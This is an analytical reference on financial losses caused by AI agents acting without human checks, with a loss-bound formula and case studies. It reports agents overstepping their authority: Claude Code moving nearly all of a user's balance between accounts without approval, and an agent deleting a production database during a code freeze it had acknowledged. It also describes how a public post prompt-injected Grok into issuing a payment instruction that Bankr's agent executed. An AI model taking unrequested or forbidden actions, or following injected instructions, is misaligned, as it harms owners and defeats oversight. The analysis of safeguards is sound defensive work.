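# Financial losses caused by AI agents acting without human verification: the incident evidence

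## How an unverified action becomes a loss, and how to measure it

AI agents are programs built on language models that plan tasks and carry them out through tools such as email, cloud accounts and, increasingly, wallets and brokerage accounts. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood, a US retail broker with about 27 million funded customers, has announced options trading by agents for all its US customers. *TON and Telegram Launch Autonomous AI Agents for Blockchain Transactions*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, says that TON Tech and Telegram offer wallets from which an agent can trade and transfer cryptocurrency without the user approving each action. Such agents can cause large financial losses when nobody checks an action before it takes effect. In documented incidents from 2026, single agents ran up or gave away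 sums from about $50,000 into six figures. Two older failures, one in automated trading and one in a bank's payments, involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can yet say how often this happens, and a human check doesn't always prevent a loss, since three people approved the bank's payment.

### What counts as an agent

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, sets four conditions for an autonomous financial agent. The agent must run on one or more language models and keep assets or payment credentials from one task to the next; plan and execute transactions independently; need no human approval for each transaction; and deal with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks and other agents.

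This definition excludes trading programs that follow fixed rules, such as the software that cost Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Greg Ruppert of FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers, makes the same distinction in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, writing that agents pursue goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". The distinction matters for losses because an engineer can, at least in principle, read a fixed-rule program and list what it will do. An agent chooses its steps based on the text it reads, so the wording of an email or a web page can change where the money goes.

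Assistants that wait for a person to confirm each transaction are also out of scope, although changing one setting can turn such an assistant into an agent. Wang and Saxena examined 26 options-trading systems and found 17 that can execute orders with no mandatory human step. Ten have no gate before execution. The other seven have a gate that the agent can clear itself, that is off by default, or that a documented setting removes. At the broker tastytrade, for instance, an order needs a token from a trial run, but the agent can both request and redeem the token. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) therefore sorts systems by the authority their owners delegate (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously), and the same model can operate at any of these levels.

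Human verification means that a person checks a specific action before it takes effect. Reading the log the next morning is monitoring, not verification. Figures on oversight rarely separate the two. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by customers of the company's Claude models. Of these calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample comes from one provider, Claude classified the calls, and "in some way" includes much looser arrangements than a person approving a payment.

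According to Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. That may well be a sensible approach for code edits, but interrupting an agent doesn't reverse a payment that has already settled.

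### One invoice, from email to settlement

Suppose a firm lets an agent pay its suppliers, and an invoice for $4,800 arrives by email. The agent reads the invoice, the supplier's record and the list of past payments. It interprets this data to work out the amount, the currency, the account to pay and whether the invoice is still open. The results become part of the agent's state, which is the information it treats as true about its own situation, such as its balance or which orders are filled. The agent decides to pay today. It calls a tool by writing a structured request with a payee, an amount and a currency, and the payment software executes the request. Once the payment settles, the money belongs to the recipient.

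A wrong state is enough to cause a financial loss, even without fraud or an unusual failure. *Agentic Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with small budgets and simulated sellers.

Three of the models passed 79 of the 80 tasks in *Agent Money Benchmark* without a payment or budget error. But some sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, and across all models the agents paid again in 52 of 108 such cases, although they could have checked their purchase history. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine repeat requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The repeat charge in one published example was a tenth of a cent, but the same mistake on the supplier's invoice would cost $4,800.

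Errors also occur in the later steps. Mao and colleagues note that an agent can reason correctly about a transaction and still submit a wrong one because of an encoding or unit-conversion error. Execution can also fail halfway. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulates traffic based on production records of agent payments. In that traffic, 20.3% of settlements fail, and agents retry 70% of the failures. Only 35% of the retries reuse the identifier that marks them as the same payment, so the other 65% pay twice, even though no attacker is involved.

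Settlement makes these errors expensive. An action is irreversible if the person responsible cannot undo it alone. A blockchain transfer is a clear example, and so is a bank transfer that comes back only if the recipient agrees. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as making payments, sending communications and permanently deleting data.

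The last useful moment for that approval is between the tool call and its execution, when the payee and amount are final. Someone who approved the plan an hour earlier ("pay the March invoices") has not seen the account number the agent will enter. A clerk who reviews the payment at that point can notice that the firm paid this invoice last week, or phone the supplier about its new bank details.

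Nobody will review many agent payments because human review costs too much. Srivastava and Paul measured a median payment of $0.007 and put the cost of one human review at 143 times that, or about a dollar. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore proposes tiered oversight, in which small payments for approved purposes go through automatically and a person reviews payments that involve a new payee or an unusual amount. That seems right to me, but it means no person checks the automatic payments.

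When no human checks a payment, only a hard limit can stop it. A hard limit is a rule, such as a spending cap, that ordinary code enforces and the agent cannot override. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system with two such limits. Before each settlement, the code checks the request against a maximum per payment (10 in their configuration), adds it to what the agent has already spent that day, and refuses it if the sum exceeds the daily budget (100). Accepted spending therefore cannot exceed the daily budget, whatever the model does. IMDA describes a similar limit on a payroll agent at the company Terminal 3. The human resources director sets the maximum bank transfer before each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks anything above it.

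An agent can break a limit that exists only in its instructions. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending ceilings set before a run, recounts a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze it had acknowledged. Nothing in the execution path enforced the freeze. The paper also reports an enforcement defect in its own software. Everything an operator could inspect was correct, and the defect would have come to light only if someone had asked which test would fail if the enforcement were deleted.

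Hard limits also miss errors that a clerk could catch. A cap of $10,000 stops a $48,000 payment caused by a misplaced decimal point, but it lets the $4,800 duplicate through unless someone has written a rule against duplicates. A cap on each payment, without a budget for the total, also allows many payments just below the cap. In Srivastava and Paul's simulations, their detectors flagged 53% of the cases in which agents split payments to stay under a limit.

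### The loss bound

How much can go wrong before someone or something stops it? Write F for the funds the agent can reach, a for the largest amount per action, r for the number of actions per minute, t for the minutes until the agent stops, and R for what the owner recovers. Then:

loss ≤ min(F, a × r × t) − R

The loss is at most the smaller of the reachable funds and the total value of the agent's actions, minus any money recovered. For example, a hypothetical firm's agent can draw on an account holding $400,000. Code caps each payment at $2,000, and the agent makes three payments a minute. A corrupted supplier file sends every payment to the wrong account, and a clerk notices after 40 minutes. By then the agent has paid out at most $2,000 × 3 × 40 = $240,000, which is less than the account holds. If the bank retrieves $90,000, the firm has lost at most $150,000.

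Changing one condition at a time gives the following, before any recovery:

| Invented case | Most that can leave the account |
|---|---|
| As described, stopped after 40 minutes | $240,000 |
| Stopped after three hours | $400,000 (the account is empty) |
| No cap on a single payment | $400,000 (one payment is enough) |
| Daily budget of $25,000 in code | $25,000 |
| A clerk approves every payment, one every two minutes, and misses the error | $40,000 |

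With the daily budget, how quickly the clerk reacts hardly matters, because the agent spends the whole budget in a little over four minutes. The budget renews each morning, though, so the maximum loss grows over a long weekend. Without a cap on single payments, the maximum loss no longer depends on the agent's speed or how long it takes to stop it, because one transfer can empty the account before a person watching a dashboard can intervene.

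The clerk in the last row would have stopped the first payment if attentive. Even an inattentive clerk slows the agent down, which limits the total but not the size of each payment. Wang and Saxena similarly argue that when brokers require approval of every order, this limits how often the agent acts, but one order can still lose any amount the account permits.

*SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, reports that a single runaway agent used about $15 of model time before anyone detected it. The paper extrapolates to more than $100 an hour for ten or more agents running uncontrolled. The loss is calculated the same way as for the invoices, but the amount per action is much smaller.

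F, the funds an agent can reach, may exceed the cash in the account. Wang and Saxena give the example of a bull put spread, in which a trader sells one put option (which obliges the trader to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the option's buyer wishes) and buys another at $95 as protection, for a net premium of $1 a share. The most the trader can lose is $400. If the agent drops the protective purchase and the premium stays at $1 a share, the maximum loss rises to $9,900. To a customer asked to approve it, the altered order looks like a routine trade that brings in a premium. Selling a call option without owning the shares carries an unlimited potential loss, because a share price has no ceiling, and 13 of the 26 systems can incur such a loss. For these trades, a must stand for the most an order can eventually lose, and F for everything the owner could come to owe.

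Borrowing has the same effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but places a leveraged bet instead. Services that bill afterwards and contracts an agent agrees to by email also create debts that the account balance does not limit. Where an agent can damage a codebase or a dataset, the bound may be unusable in advance because nobody knows what the damage would cost. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, attribute this difficulty to the owner having to hand over access before anyone can verify the outcome.

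### Notional loss, realised loss and "high-impact"

The amount lost is clear for dollars in a bank account, but two honest people can report very different figures for the same error when the assets are thinly traded. Notional loss is the amount lost, valued at the market price at the time of the error. Realised loss is how much worse off the owner is after recoveries, valued at prices the owner could have obtained.

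Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent sends a stranger 300,000 tokens when the quoted price is $1. The notional loss is $300,000. But few people trade the token, so selling the whole holding would have pushed the price down and brought the owner only $120,000. If the stranger returns $30,000, the realised loss is $90,000. When calculated from quoted prices, the loss bound limits the notional loss and can be several times the realised loss.

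"High-impact" has a relative and an absolute sense in what follows. A loss is high-impact for its owner if it is large relative to the owner's means: $50,000 can close a small business and would barely register at a large bank. For comparison between cases there are also absolute bands, applied to realised loss where anyone has established it and to notional loss otherwise:

- under $100,000
- from $100,000 up to $10 million
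- above $10 million
- market-wide, where losses spread through prices or failed payments to people who had no dealings with the agent

The bands are this reference's own and have no official standing. The market-wide band has no dollar figure because the loss bound covers only one agent and one owner. According to Mao and colleagues, many agents built on similar models could react to the same signal at once and together cause a crash, even if each stayed within its authorised limits. No cap on a single agent would prevent such a crash.

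## Two crypto agents that sent away six-figure sums in 2026

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency. It instead sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, which press reports valued at between $250,000 and $450,000. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, works at OpenAI and previously led AI at the coding startup Cline. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash, traces the error from a software crash to the transfer. Nobody had attacked the agent, but ten weeks later someone manipulated two AI systems into sending a similar sum from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

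### The crash before the transfer

Pash built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and keeps it running. For some weeks he let the agent read and write but gave it no money and no contact with other people. On 20 February he gave it an X account, access to trading software, and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told the agent to turn the $50,000 into $1 million and to make no mistakes. He deliberately kept restrictions light, and he advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations and to avoid telling it what not to do.

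Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's name, put 5% of the supply in the agent's wallet and directed the token's trading fees there. When people on X begged the agent for money, it would regularly buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to one of them and post a mocking remark. Pash found this amusing and let it continue.

OpenClaw keeps what an agent has learned in three layers of memory:

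- The conversation context holds recent messages, tool calls and their results. The model reads this directly when it writes its next response, and a transcript file on disk keeps a copy.
- Workspace files describe the agent's personality and tools and hold its long-term notes. OpenClaw inserts them into the prompt at the start of every session.
- A search index over those notes lets the agent look up a passage by its meaning.

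When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary. Just before doing so, it prompts the agent to write anything important to its files. This step should save a balance that the agent has seen only in a tool result.

On the day of the transfer, that step never ran. Pash found that the agent had been inactive for over six hours. One of its tool calls contained a tool name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The malformed call stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected every request that included it before it reached the model. Summarising the conversation failed with the same error because it also required a request to the model. Pash had to open a new session with an empty context. OpenClaw's developers had apparently already fixed the bug, but he was running an older version.

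The workspace files survived, so the new session started with the agent's personality, tools and notes. But the old context was lost, and the agent had never written down that the wallet already held some 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash told it to catch up by reading its earlier conversations. From these it recovered the routine of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the balance. Pash apologised for the interruption and told it to carry on.

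An X user called "treasure David" then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it.

### A missing subtraction

At the prices that the press valuations imply, $300 bought somewhere between 36,000 and 63,000 tokens. The purchase therefore changed the balance by about a tenth of one percent. Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that the wallet held 52,400,000 tokens before the purchase and 52,440,000 after it. The correct gift was:

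balance after − balance before = 52,440,000 − 52,400,000 = 40,000 tokens

The agent skipped the subtraction and sent 52,440,000. By Pash's figure, that was worth $450,000, 1,500 times the $300 it had intended to send.

One line of code would have prevented this by subtracting the wallet's token balance before the purchase from its balance afterward. That difference would also include any other tokens that arrived between the two readings, and strangers were sending tokens to this wallet. It would be safer to take the number from the record of the purchase, which shows how many tokens the trade delivered.

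The blockchain publicly showed the balance of 52 million tokens, so Pash overstates a little in writing that knowledge of them existed in the dead session "and nowhere else". The agent could have queried the balance before buying, but nothing in its setup required it to. A memory file would have helped here, but such a file can go out of date, whereas a balance read immediately before each payment is at most a few seconds old.

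The blockchain confirms the transfer, but the evidence for its cause is mainly Pash's account. The crypto news site ForkLog cites an X user who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52.439 million because it misread a raw number from a data service. A thousandfold error would be unlikely to match the wallet's balance exactly unless the agent had taken the number from that balance, and in that case the explanation is largely the same as Pash's. The market site CryptoRank relies on the agent's own report, in which the agent blamed unreliable arithmetic. The agent's statements are poor evidence, however, because it also posted that it had tried to send "four dollars" when the request was for 4 SOL. A summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misread request, although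 by Pash's account the agent bought about the right amount.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, quotes an X user who noticed that the recipient had moved his proceeds to a wallet already holding $50,000. This is weak evidence of collusion, but the owner benefited from the publicity because the token's price rose after the error and the agent's wallet earned fees from the trading. He also gave the only detailed account of what went wrong inside the agent.

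Pash had been talking to the agent in the same session, yet he learned of the transfer only when people on X tagged him. He was supervising the agent but not verifying its payments. Whether verification would have stopped the transfer depends on what the screen would have shown him. Someone approving gifts all afternoon might approve "send 52,440,000 LOBSTAR" because each token was worth less than a cent. The same line with "about $441,000" next to it would be hard to miss. At a few gifts a day, approving each one would also have taken him very little time.

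A hard limit of, say, $1,000 per gift would have stopped the transfer even with nobody present. The limit would need a price source to convert tokens into dollars, or it could restrict each gift to a small share of the holding. An owner who thinks only about his own deposit will set such limits badly. Pash put in $50,000 and probably regarded that as the amount at risk, but strangers had since sent the wallet tokens quoted at several times as much. Their transfers increased the reachable funds F in the loss bound without any decision by him.

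### What 52 million tokens were worth

Press reports give different values for the transfer, partly because they priced the tokens at different times. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 when the article was written. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, gives $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later, but SolanaFloor treats $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer.

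| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| About $40,000 | The recipient's proceeds from selling |
| $250,000 | Value at the transfer, according to ForkLog and Oramas; the agent also posted "a quarter million dollars" |
| $441,788 | Value shown with the transaction that the agent posted, according to Godbole |
| $450,000 | The rounded figure that Godbole and Pash use |
| Almost $550,000 | The same number of tokens later, according to SolanaFloor |

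Godbole's price data point towards the higher valuation but don't settle it. He reports a price of $0.01099 after a 32% rise in 24 hours, so a token cost about $0.0083 a day before he wrote. At that price, the 53 million tokens he counts would have been worth about $441,000. But a token like this can lose half its value and regain it within hours, so a price from roughly the right day doesn't establish the price at the minute of the transfer. The lower figure, $250,000, was still in use in August, when Finder published *What happens to your money* (2026).

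All of these except the first are notional losses, far above what a sale could have brought in. LOBSTAR traded in a pool, a pot of tokens and cash (in this case SOL) from which anyone can buy and into which anyone can sell. In the commonest design, the price of a token is the cash in the pool divided by the tokens in it, and each trade must leave the two quantities with the same product as before. A large sale adds many tokens and removes much of the cash, so the price falls while the sale is still going on. If the pool holds cash worth C, and a seller brings tokens with a quoted value of V, then, ignoring fees:

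proceeds = C × V / (C + V)

The seller never receives more than C, however large V is. CryptoRank puts LOBSTAR's liquidity, meaning the total value in the pool, at $300,000. If half of that was cash, C was $150,000. Tokens quoted at $250,000 would have brought in about $94,000, and tokens quoted at $441,788 about $112,000. Raising the quoted value by more than three quarters adds only about a fifth to the proceeds. Pash couldn't have sold his holding for $450,000 that afternoon either.

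The recipient received even less than the formula predicts. SolanaFloor and Oramas both report, from blockchain data, that he sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. That fits a pool less than a third as large as the one CryptoRank describes, which is plausible if CryptoRank's figure dates from after the price had risen. In that case, the whole holding was worth about $40,000 in a quick sale. If the pool did hold $300,000 when he sold, $40,000 corresponds to a sale of only about an eighth to a fifth of the tokens. The rest would then have kept some value, and the whole holding was worth perhaps $100,000 in a quick sale.

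So the realised loss was probably well under half of the headline figure. Pash had paid nothing for the tokens, which were a gift from strangers, and his $50,000 was not part of the transfer. He still lost something he could have sold, but that is hardly the same as losing savings. The story also drew in traders. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in the token within 24 hours, and part of the fees went to the agent's wallet, which according to Pash held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

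Pash was therefore better off than when he had funded the wallet two days earlier. Nobody can say whether the mistake itself made him money, because without it he would have kept the tokens but had less publicity and collected lower fees. The case falls in the $100,000 to $10 million band by notional loss, but probably in the lowest band by realised loss.

A thin market can also cause a loss of real money, as it did in a case that involved no AI agent. DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* describes a person who exchanged $50 million of USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, for a cryptocurrency called AAVE. The order was far too large for the available supply and returned only 324 AAVE, worth $35,912. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, said his team would try to return $600,000 in fees, which would still leave the user more than $49 million short. Because the user paid with a token pegged to the dollar,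 the thin market caused the loss rather than reducing it on paper. The software had displayed a warning and required the user to tick a box accepting the risk, so the case also shows that a confirmation box can fail to prevent a large loss, whether or not the user read the warning.

### The Grok wallet: a public reply executed as an order

Bankr is a service that lets people on X create and trade tokens by posting instructions to its AI agent. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains that Bankr sets up a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok replies to users through its own X account, so it got a wallet the same way. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said no one at xAI administered the wallet.

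As with Lobstar Wilde, the money in Grok's wallet had come from outsiders. On 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a token to launch through Bankr, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB. Grok's wallet counted as the token's creator and began to collect trading fees. Later that day, the newsletter Bankless reports, another user prompted Grok to send out about 4 ETH of those fees (ETH is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain). In response, Bankr made its software ignore Grok.

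This hard limit would have prevented what happened fourteen months later, but Bankr had meanwhile rewritten its agent from scratch, and the block was not carried over to the new version. Like the enforcement defect that *Bounded Loops* reports, the gap would not have been visible from outside. A routine test could have revealed it by posting an order from a blocked account with a trivial sum in its wallet and checking that nothing moved.

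On 4 May 2026 a stranger's public post to Grok led it to publish a payment instruction. Bankr's agent treated the instruction as if the wallet's owner had given it, and signed and broadcast a transfer of 3 billion DRB to the stranger's address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an AI system receives text as material to work on but follows it as a command.

Each program did something close to its ordinary job, and the problem came from connecting them. Grok answered a public post, and Bankr carried out an order from an account authorized to give orders. Bankr accepted the account's name as proof that the owner wanted the payment. That rule is reasonable for a person's account as long as nobody has stolen the password, but anyone on X could influence what Grok's account posted. Once the block was gone, the public could reach the wallet through Grok. Bankr stressed that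 it did not hold the wallet's keys, but this offered no protection because its software could still trigger a valid transfer.

The valuations vary less than in the February case. BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 in its headline and about $174,000 as the value at the time of the transfer. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives $200,000. The recipient moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and his X profile disappeared within minutes.

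The recipient returned about 80% of the funds to Bankr, and the remainder is in dispute. 0xDeployer said that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the recipient reportedly kept some DRB as an informal reward for exposing the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group of the token's supporters, instead calls the episode theft and says the recipient offered to return 80% only after the community had found out who he was.

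A fair first estimate of the realised loss is $30,000 to $40,000, a fifth of $150,000 to $200,000. This assumes that the 80% refers to the tokens' quoted value and not to the sale proceeds, which BeInCrypto doesn't report. If the sale brought in $120,000 and the man returned 80% of that, the $96,000 would cover only 55% of tokens valued at $174,000, though Bankr could perhaps buy back more of them at the lower price his selling had caused.

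It is also hard to say whose loss it was. xAI had never managed the wallet, Bankr denied holding it, and DRB holders regarded the money as in some sense theirs. The lack of a clear owner also matters for verification, because a rule that a person must approve large transfers only works if someone has that role, and nobody did for this wallet.

The recovery was exceptionally lucky because it depended on an amateur investigation that identified the recipient, and on his willingness to pay. R is the term in the loss bound that an owner controls least, and here it accounts for most of the difference between a six-figure loss and a five-figure one. CryptoSlate similarly objects that the outcome depended on coordination after the transaction, when limits set beforehand should have contained the loss.

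Bankr has since restored a stricter version of the block. It has also added permissions for the access keys that programs use, a way to accept orders only from chosen IP addresses, and a switch that disables actions triggered by replies on X. BeInCrypto describes the address restriction as optional, and each account has its own setting for the switch. These settings help owners who are already thinking about the risk, but an account that acquired its wallet automatically may not have such an owner.

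### Accident, manipulation and the checks that fit them

Lobstar Wilde treated a balance as the size of a purchase, and Bankr's agent treated a chatbot's public reply as its owner's decision. Both agents read their input correctly but misinterpreted what it represented. The balance was 52 million and the reply did come from Grok's account, so checking the data for accuracy would not have caught either error.

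Lobstar Wilde sent its tokens to a man who had asked for $320, but the same error would have occurred with a routine gift to anyone else. An attacker, by contrast, chooses the target and the moment, disposes of the proceeds before anyone reacts, and can return if the vulnerability remains. Fixing the subtraction makes the same accident unlikely to recur, but an attacker can reword a blocked message, so Bankr's rule had to apply to the source of the order, regardless of its wording.

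*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of payment rules that a program can check: a fixed cap on each payment and a list of approved recipients. A cap would have stopped both transfers. An approved list would have protected the Grok wallet, which had no evident reason to pay strangers, but it would have been useless for Lobstar Wilde, which routinely gave tokens to strangers.

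Rules about authorisation are harder for a program to check. According to the same paper, many agents don't record a user's permission as a separate, structured item. It appears only in the conversation, in ordinary language, alongside everything else the agent has read. In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the proposed checker detected 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation. When the team changed the agents' software to record permissions and similar facts explicitly, detection rose to 79.8%. With such records, Bankr's agent could have required a signed approval naming the payee and the amount, and a public reply would not have met that requirement.

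Those checks take place after the event and lead to compensation, which owners can seldom get today. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit the companies' liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that limit, a customer who pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400. Finder likewise tells ordinary investors that users are responsible for an agent's mistakes. Under the insurance scheme, an agent's provider would deposit money in advance and pay a fixed sum for each proven violation. That sum can still fall far short of the damage, and paying it does not recover the tokens.

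### A transfer nobody requested

In a smaller case from 2026, a user reported asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one position on the crypto exchange Bitget. According to the complaint, the agent wrote and ran code that, without the user's approval, moved about 1,446 USDT, nearly all of the user's available balance, from the account for ordinary trading to the account for futures, which are contracts on later prices. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) summarises the complaint and cites it as issue 46947 in Claude Code's public bug reports. *AI Coding Safety Report 2026* (yurukusa, 2026) lists what appears to be the same transfer under a different issue number and dates it to March.

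The agent exceeded its authority, but it is not clear that anyone lost money. The funds stayed with their owner, who could normally move them back without anyone else's help, so the transfer doesn't count as irreversible. It did change the risk, because money in a futures account can serve as collateral, and an exchange may use it to cover losses on open positions. Neither summary reports that this happened.

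The limits that would have contained the two larger transfers would have done little to stop this one. A $2,000 cap allows a $1,446 payment, and any sensible list of approved recipients includes the user's own accounts. The transfer was wrong only because the user had asked for something else, and a person who saw it before execution would have recognised that at once. Halamish and Tokarev recommend requiring explicit approval for every transfer, which would give someone closing a single position one more line to read.

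An agent can also lose money while following its instructions. ForkLog reports that Kevin Xu, the head of Alpha AI, gave an agent access to a portfolio and told it to earn $1 million by trading. The agent tried 25 strategies, produced more than 3,000 reports and lost the entire portfolio on its trades.

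## An accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in under an hour

An agent can lose money even without access to funds, because every request it makes to a paid service adds to a bill that its owner sees later. At a global financial-services firm, an agent was reconciling anomalies in the accounting ledger, which means working out why entries that should match don't. Although nobody had attacked the agent, one damaged record sent it into a loop of more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

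The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy on what its staff saw in the field. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) retells the case from that coverage in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and adds no figures. Mandiant doesn't name the affected firm, so outsiders can't check the bill, and every account of the case goes back to Mandiant. Mandiant is well placed to know because it investigates such incidents, but it also sells protection against them.

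### A null value and a failed tool

A null is the marker a database stores where a value is missing. It differs from zero because an invoice with a null amount could be for any sum. In most databases 100 plus null is null, so one missing value can leave a whole calculation without a result. The null in this ledger was also corrupted, which presumably means the software no longer recognised it as a missing value. The agent called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed.

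An ordinary accounting program usually raises an error at this point and stops, unless its programmer wrote instructions for that error. Someone finds the row and fixes it in the morning. Ordinary code can also get stuck in a loop, because programmers often make it retry after a failure and sometimes forget to limit the number of retries. But each retry typically costs a tiny fraction of a cent in computing time.

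An agent runs in a loop by design. Its software sends the conversation so far to the language model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The software adds error messages in the same way. Developers train models to work around obstacles, and customers mostly want this, because an agent that stopped at the first missing file would be of little use. A message such as "could not format value" therefore tends to produce another attempt. Unless the surrounding code limits the number of rounds, the loop ends only when the model returns a final answer.

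The attempts don't have to be identical, either. A model can try a different date format, then a different tool, then a query for the previous value. A simple check for repeated requests would miss all of these.

A test that gave the agent a ledger with one broken row might well have caught the fault. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught it, because no adversary was involved, but that is true only of tests that imitate attackers.

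### $833 a minute

The agent made slightly more than 15,000 calls for $50,000, or about $3.30 a call. It made them in under an hour, averaging at least 250 calls and $833 a minute. *SPOQ* projected a little over $100 an hour for a whole team of runaway coding agents, about one five-hundredth of this rate.

In the loss bound, a is $3.33, r is 250 per minute and t is at most 60 minutes, which gives about $50,000. The reachable funds F hardly matter here because the provider bills afterwards, so only the running time t limited the loss.

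For a single request, $3.33 is a high price. One possible reason is that the loop made its own calls more expensive. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and the model has to read the whole conversation again in every round. Suppose the conversation starts at c tokens, each failure adds k tokens, and the price is p per token. Ignoring what the model writes, n calls cost:

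p × (c × n + k × n × (n − 1) / 2)

In an invented example, tokens cost $5 per million, the first call uses 20,000 tokens, and each failure adds 500 to the next call. The first call then costs 10 cents and the thousandth about $2.60. The thousand calls together cost about $1,350, compared with $100 if every call had cost the same as the first. Models have a maximum conversation length, so the cost per call eventually stops growing. An expensive outside data service would also explain the price.

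The speed suggests that the agent made calls in parallel. A language model often takes several seconds to reply, so a single chain of calls, each waiting for the last, would struggle to reach four a second. Churchill describes the loop as recursive, meaning that a procedure starts further copies of itself. If every failed attempt started two more, 14 rounds would produce 16,383 calls. This branching is a guess, but it affects how an engineer should write the limit. A maximum of 20 attempts in each branch would allow about a million calls, so the limit has to count attempts across the whole task.

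Two simple limits would have removed nearly all of the loss. One is a spending cap that code checks before each call. The other is a loop breaker, which halts the agent after a set number of failures and passes the problem to a person. At the average price per call, they would have left the following:

| Limit | Cloud charges |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| $200 cap, checked before each call | $200 (60 calls, about 14 seconds) |
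| Halt after 20 failed attempts, one call each | $67 |
| Halt after 20 failed attempts, ten calls each | $667 |
| $200 cap that takes effect ten minutes late | About $8,500 |

Code that enforces the $200 cap has to count the highest possible price of each call against the cap before sending it. If it counted only finished calls, and each call took ten seconds, about 42 calls would still be under way when the total reached $200, and they would add another $140.

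A person could not have kept up with verifying 250 calls a minute, and any one of them would have looked harmless. An accountant could have helped much more by opening the ledger after the twentieth failure, finding the damaged entry, and correcting it or setting it aside. Srivastava and Paul estimate that a human review costs about a dollar. That may be low for a puzzling ledger entry, but even an hour of an accountant's time costs far less than $50,000.

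### What the bill leaves out

The loop also disrupted live business transactions, but the $50,000 covers only cloud charges. For a global financial firm, an hour of disrupted billing could easily cost more than that, once staff have traced the affected transactions and dealt with the customers. It could also have cost very little, if only a few payments went through late. Based on the known charges, the case belongs in the band under $100,000.

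Churchill blames the disruption on the agent's permissions. The agent could read and write directly to the firm's billing databases, although reconciling a ledger requires only reading it and, at most, proposing corrections. If a person or a second program had applied the corrections, the loop could have wasted money without changing live data. This is good advice because there would be few enough corrections for a person to verify, but it may not have prevented the disruption. Thousands of rapid queries can slow a database for everyone else even if none of them changes a record. If that is what disrupted the transactions, the firm also needed to limit the rate of calls or give the agent a separate copy of the data to read.

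### Servers for a hobby network

A smaller case from May 2026 is much better documented. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the technology that connects internet providers. According to Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, an agent asked the network's administrators on 9 May to register it so that it could index the network. Its operator had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's access key for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, would expire.

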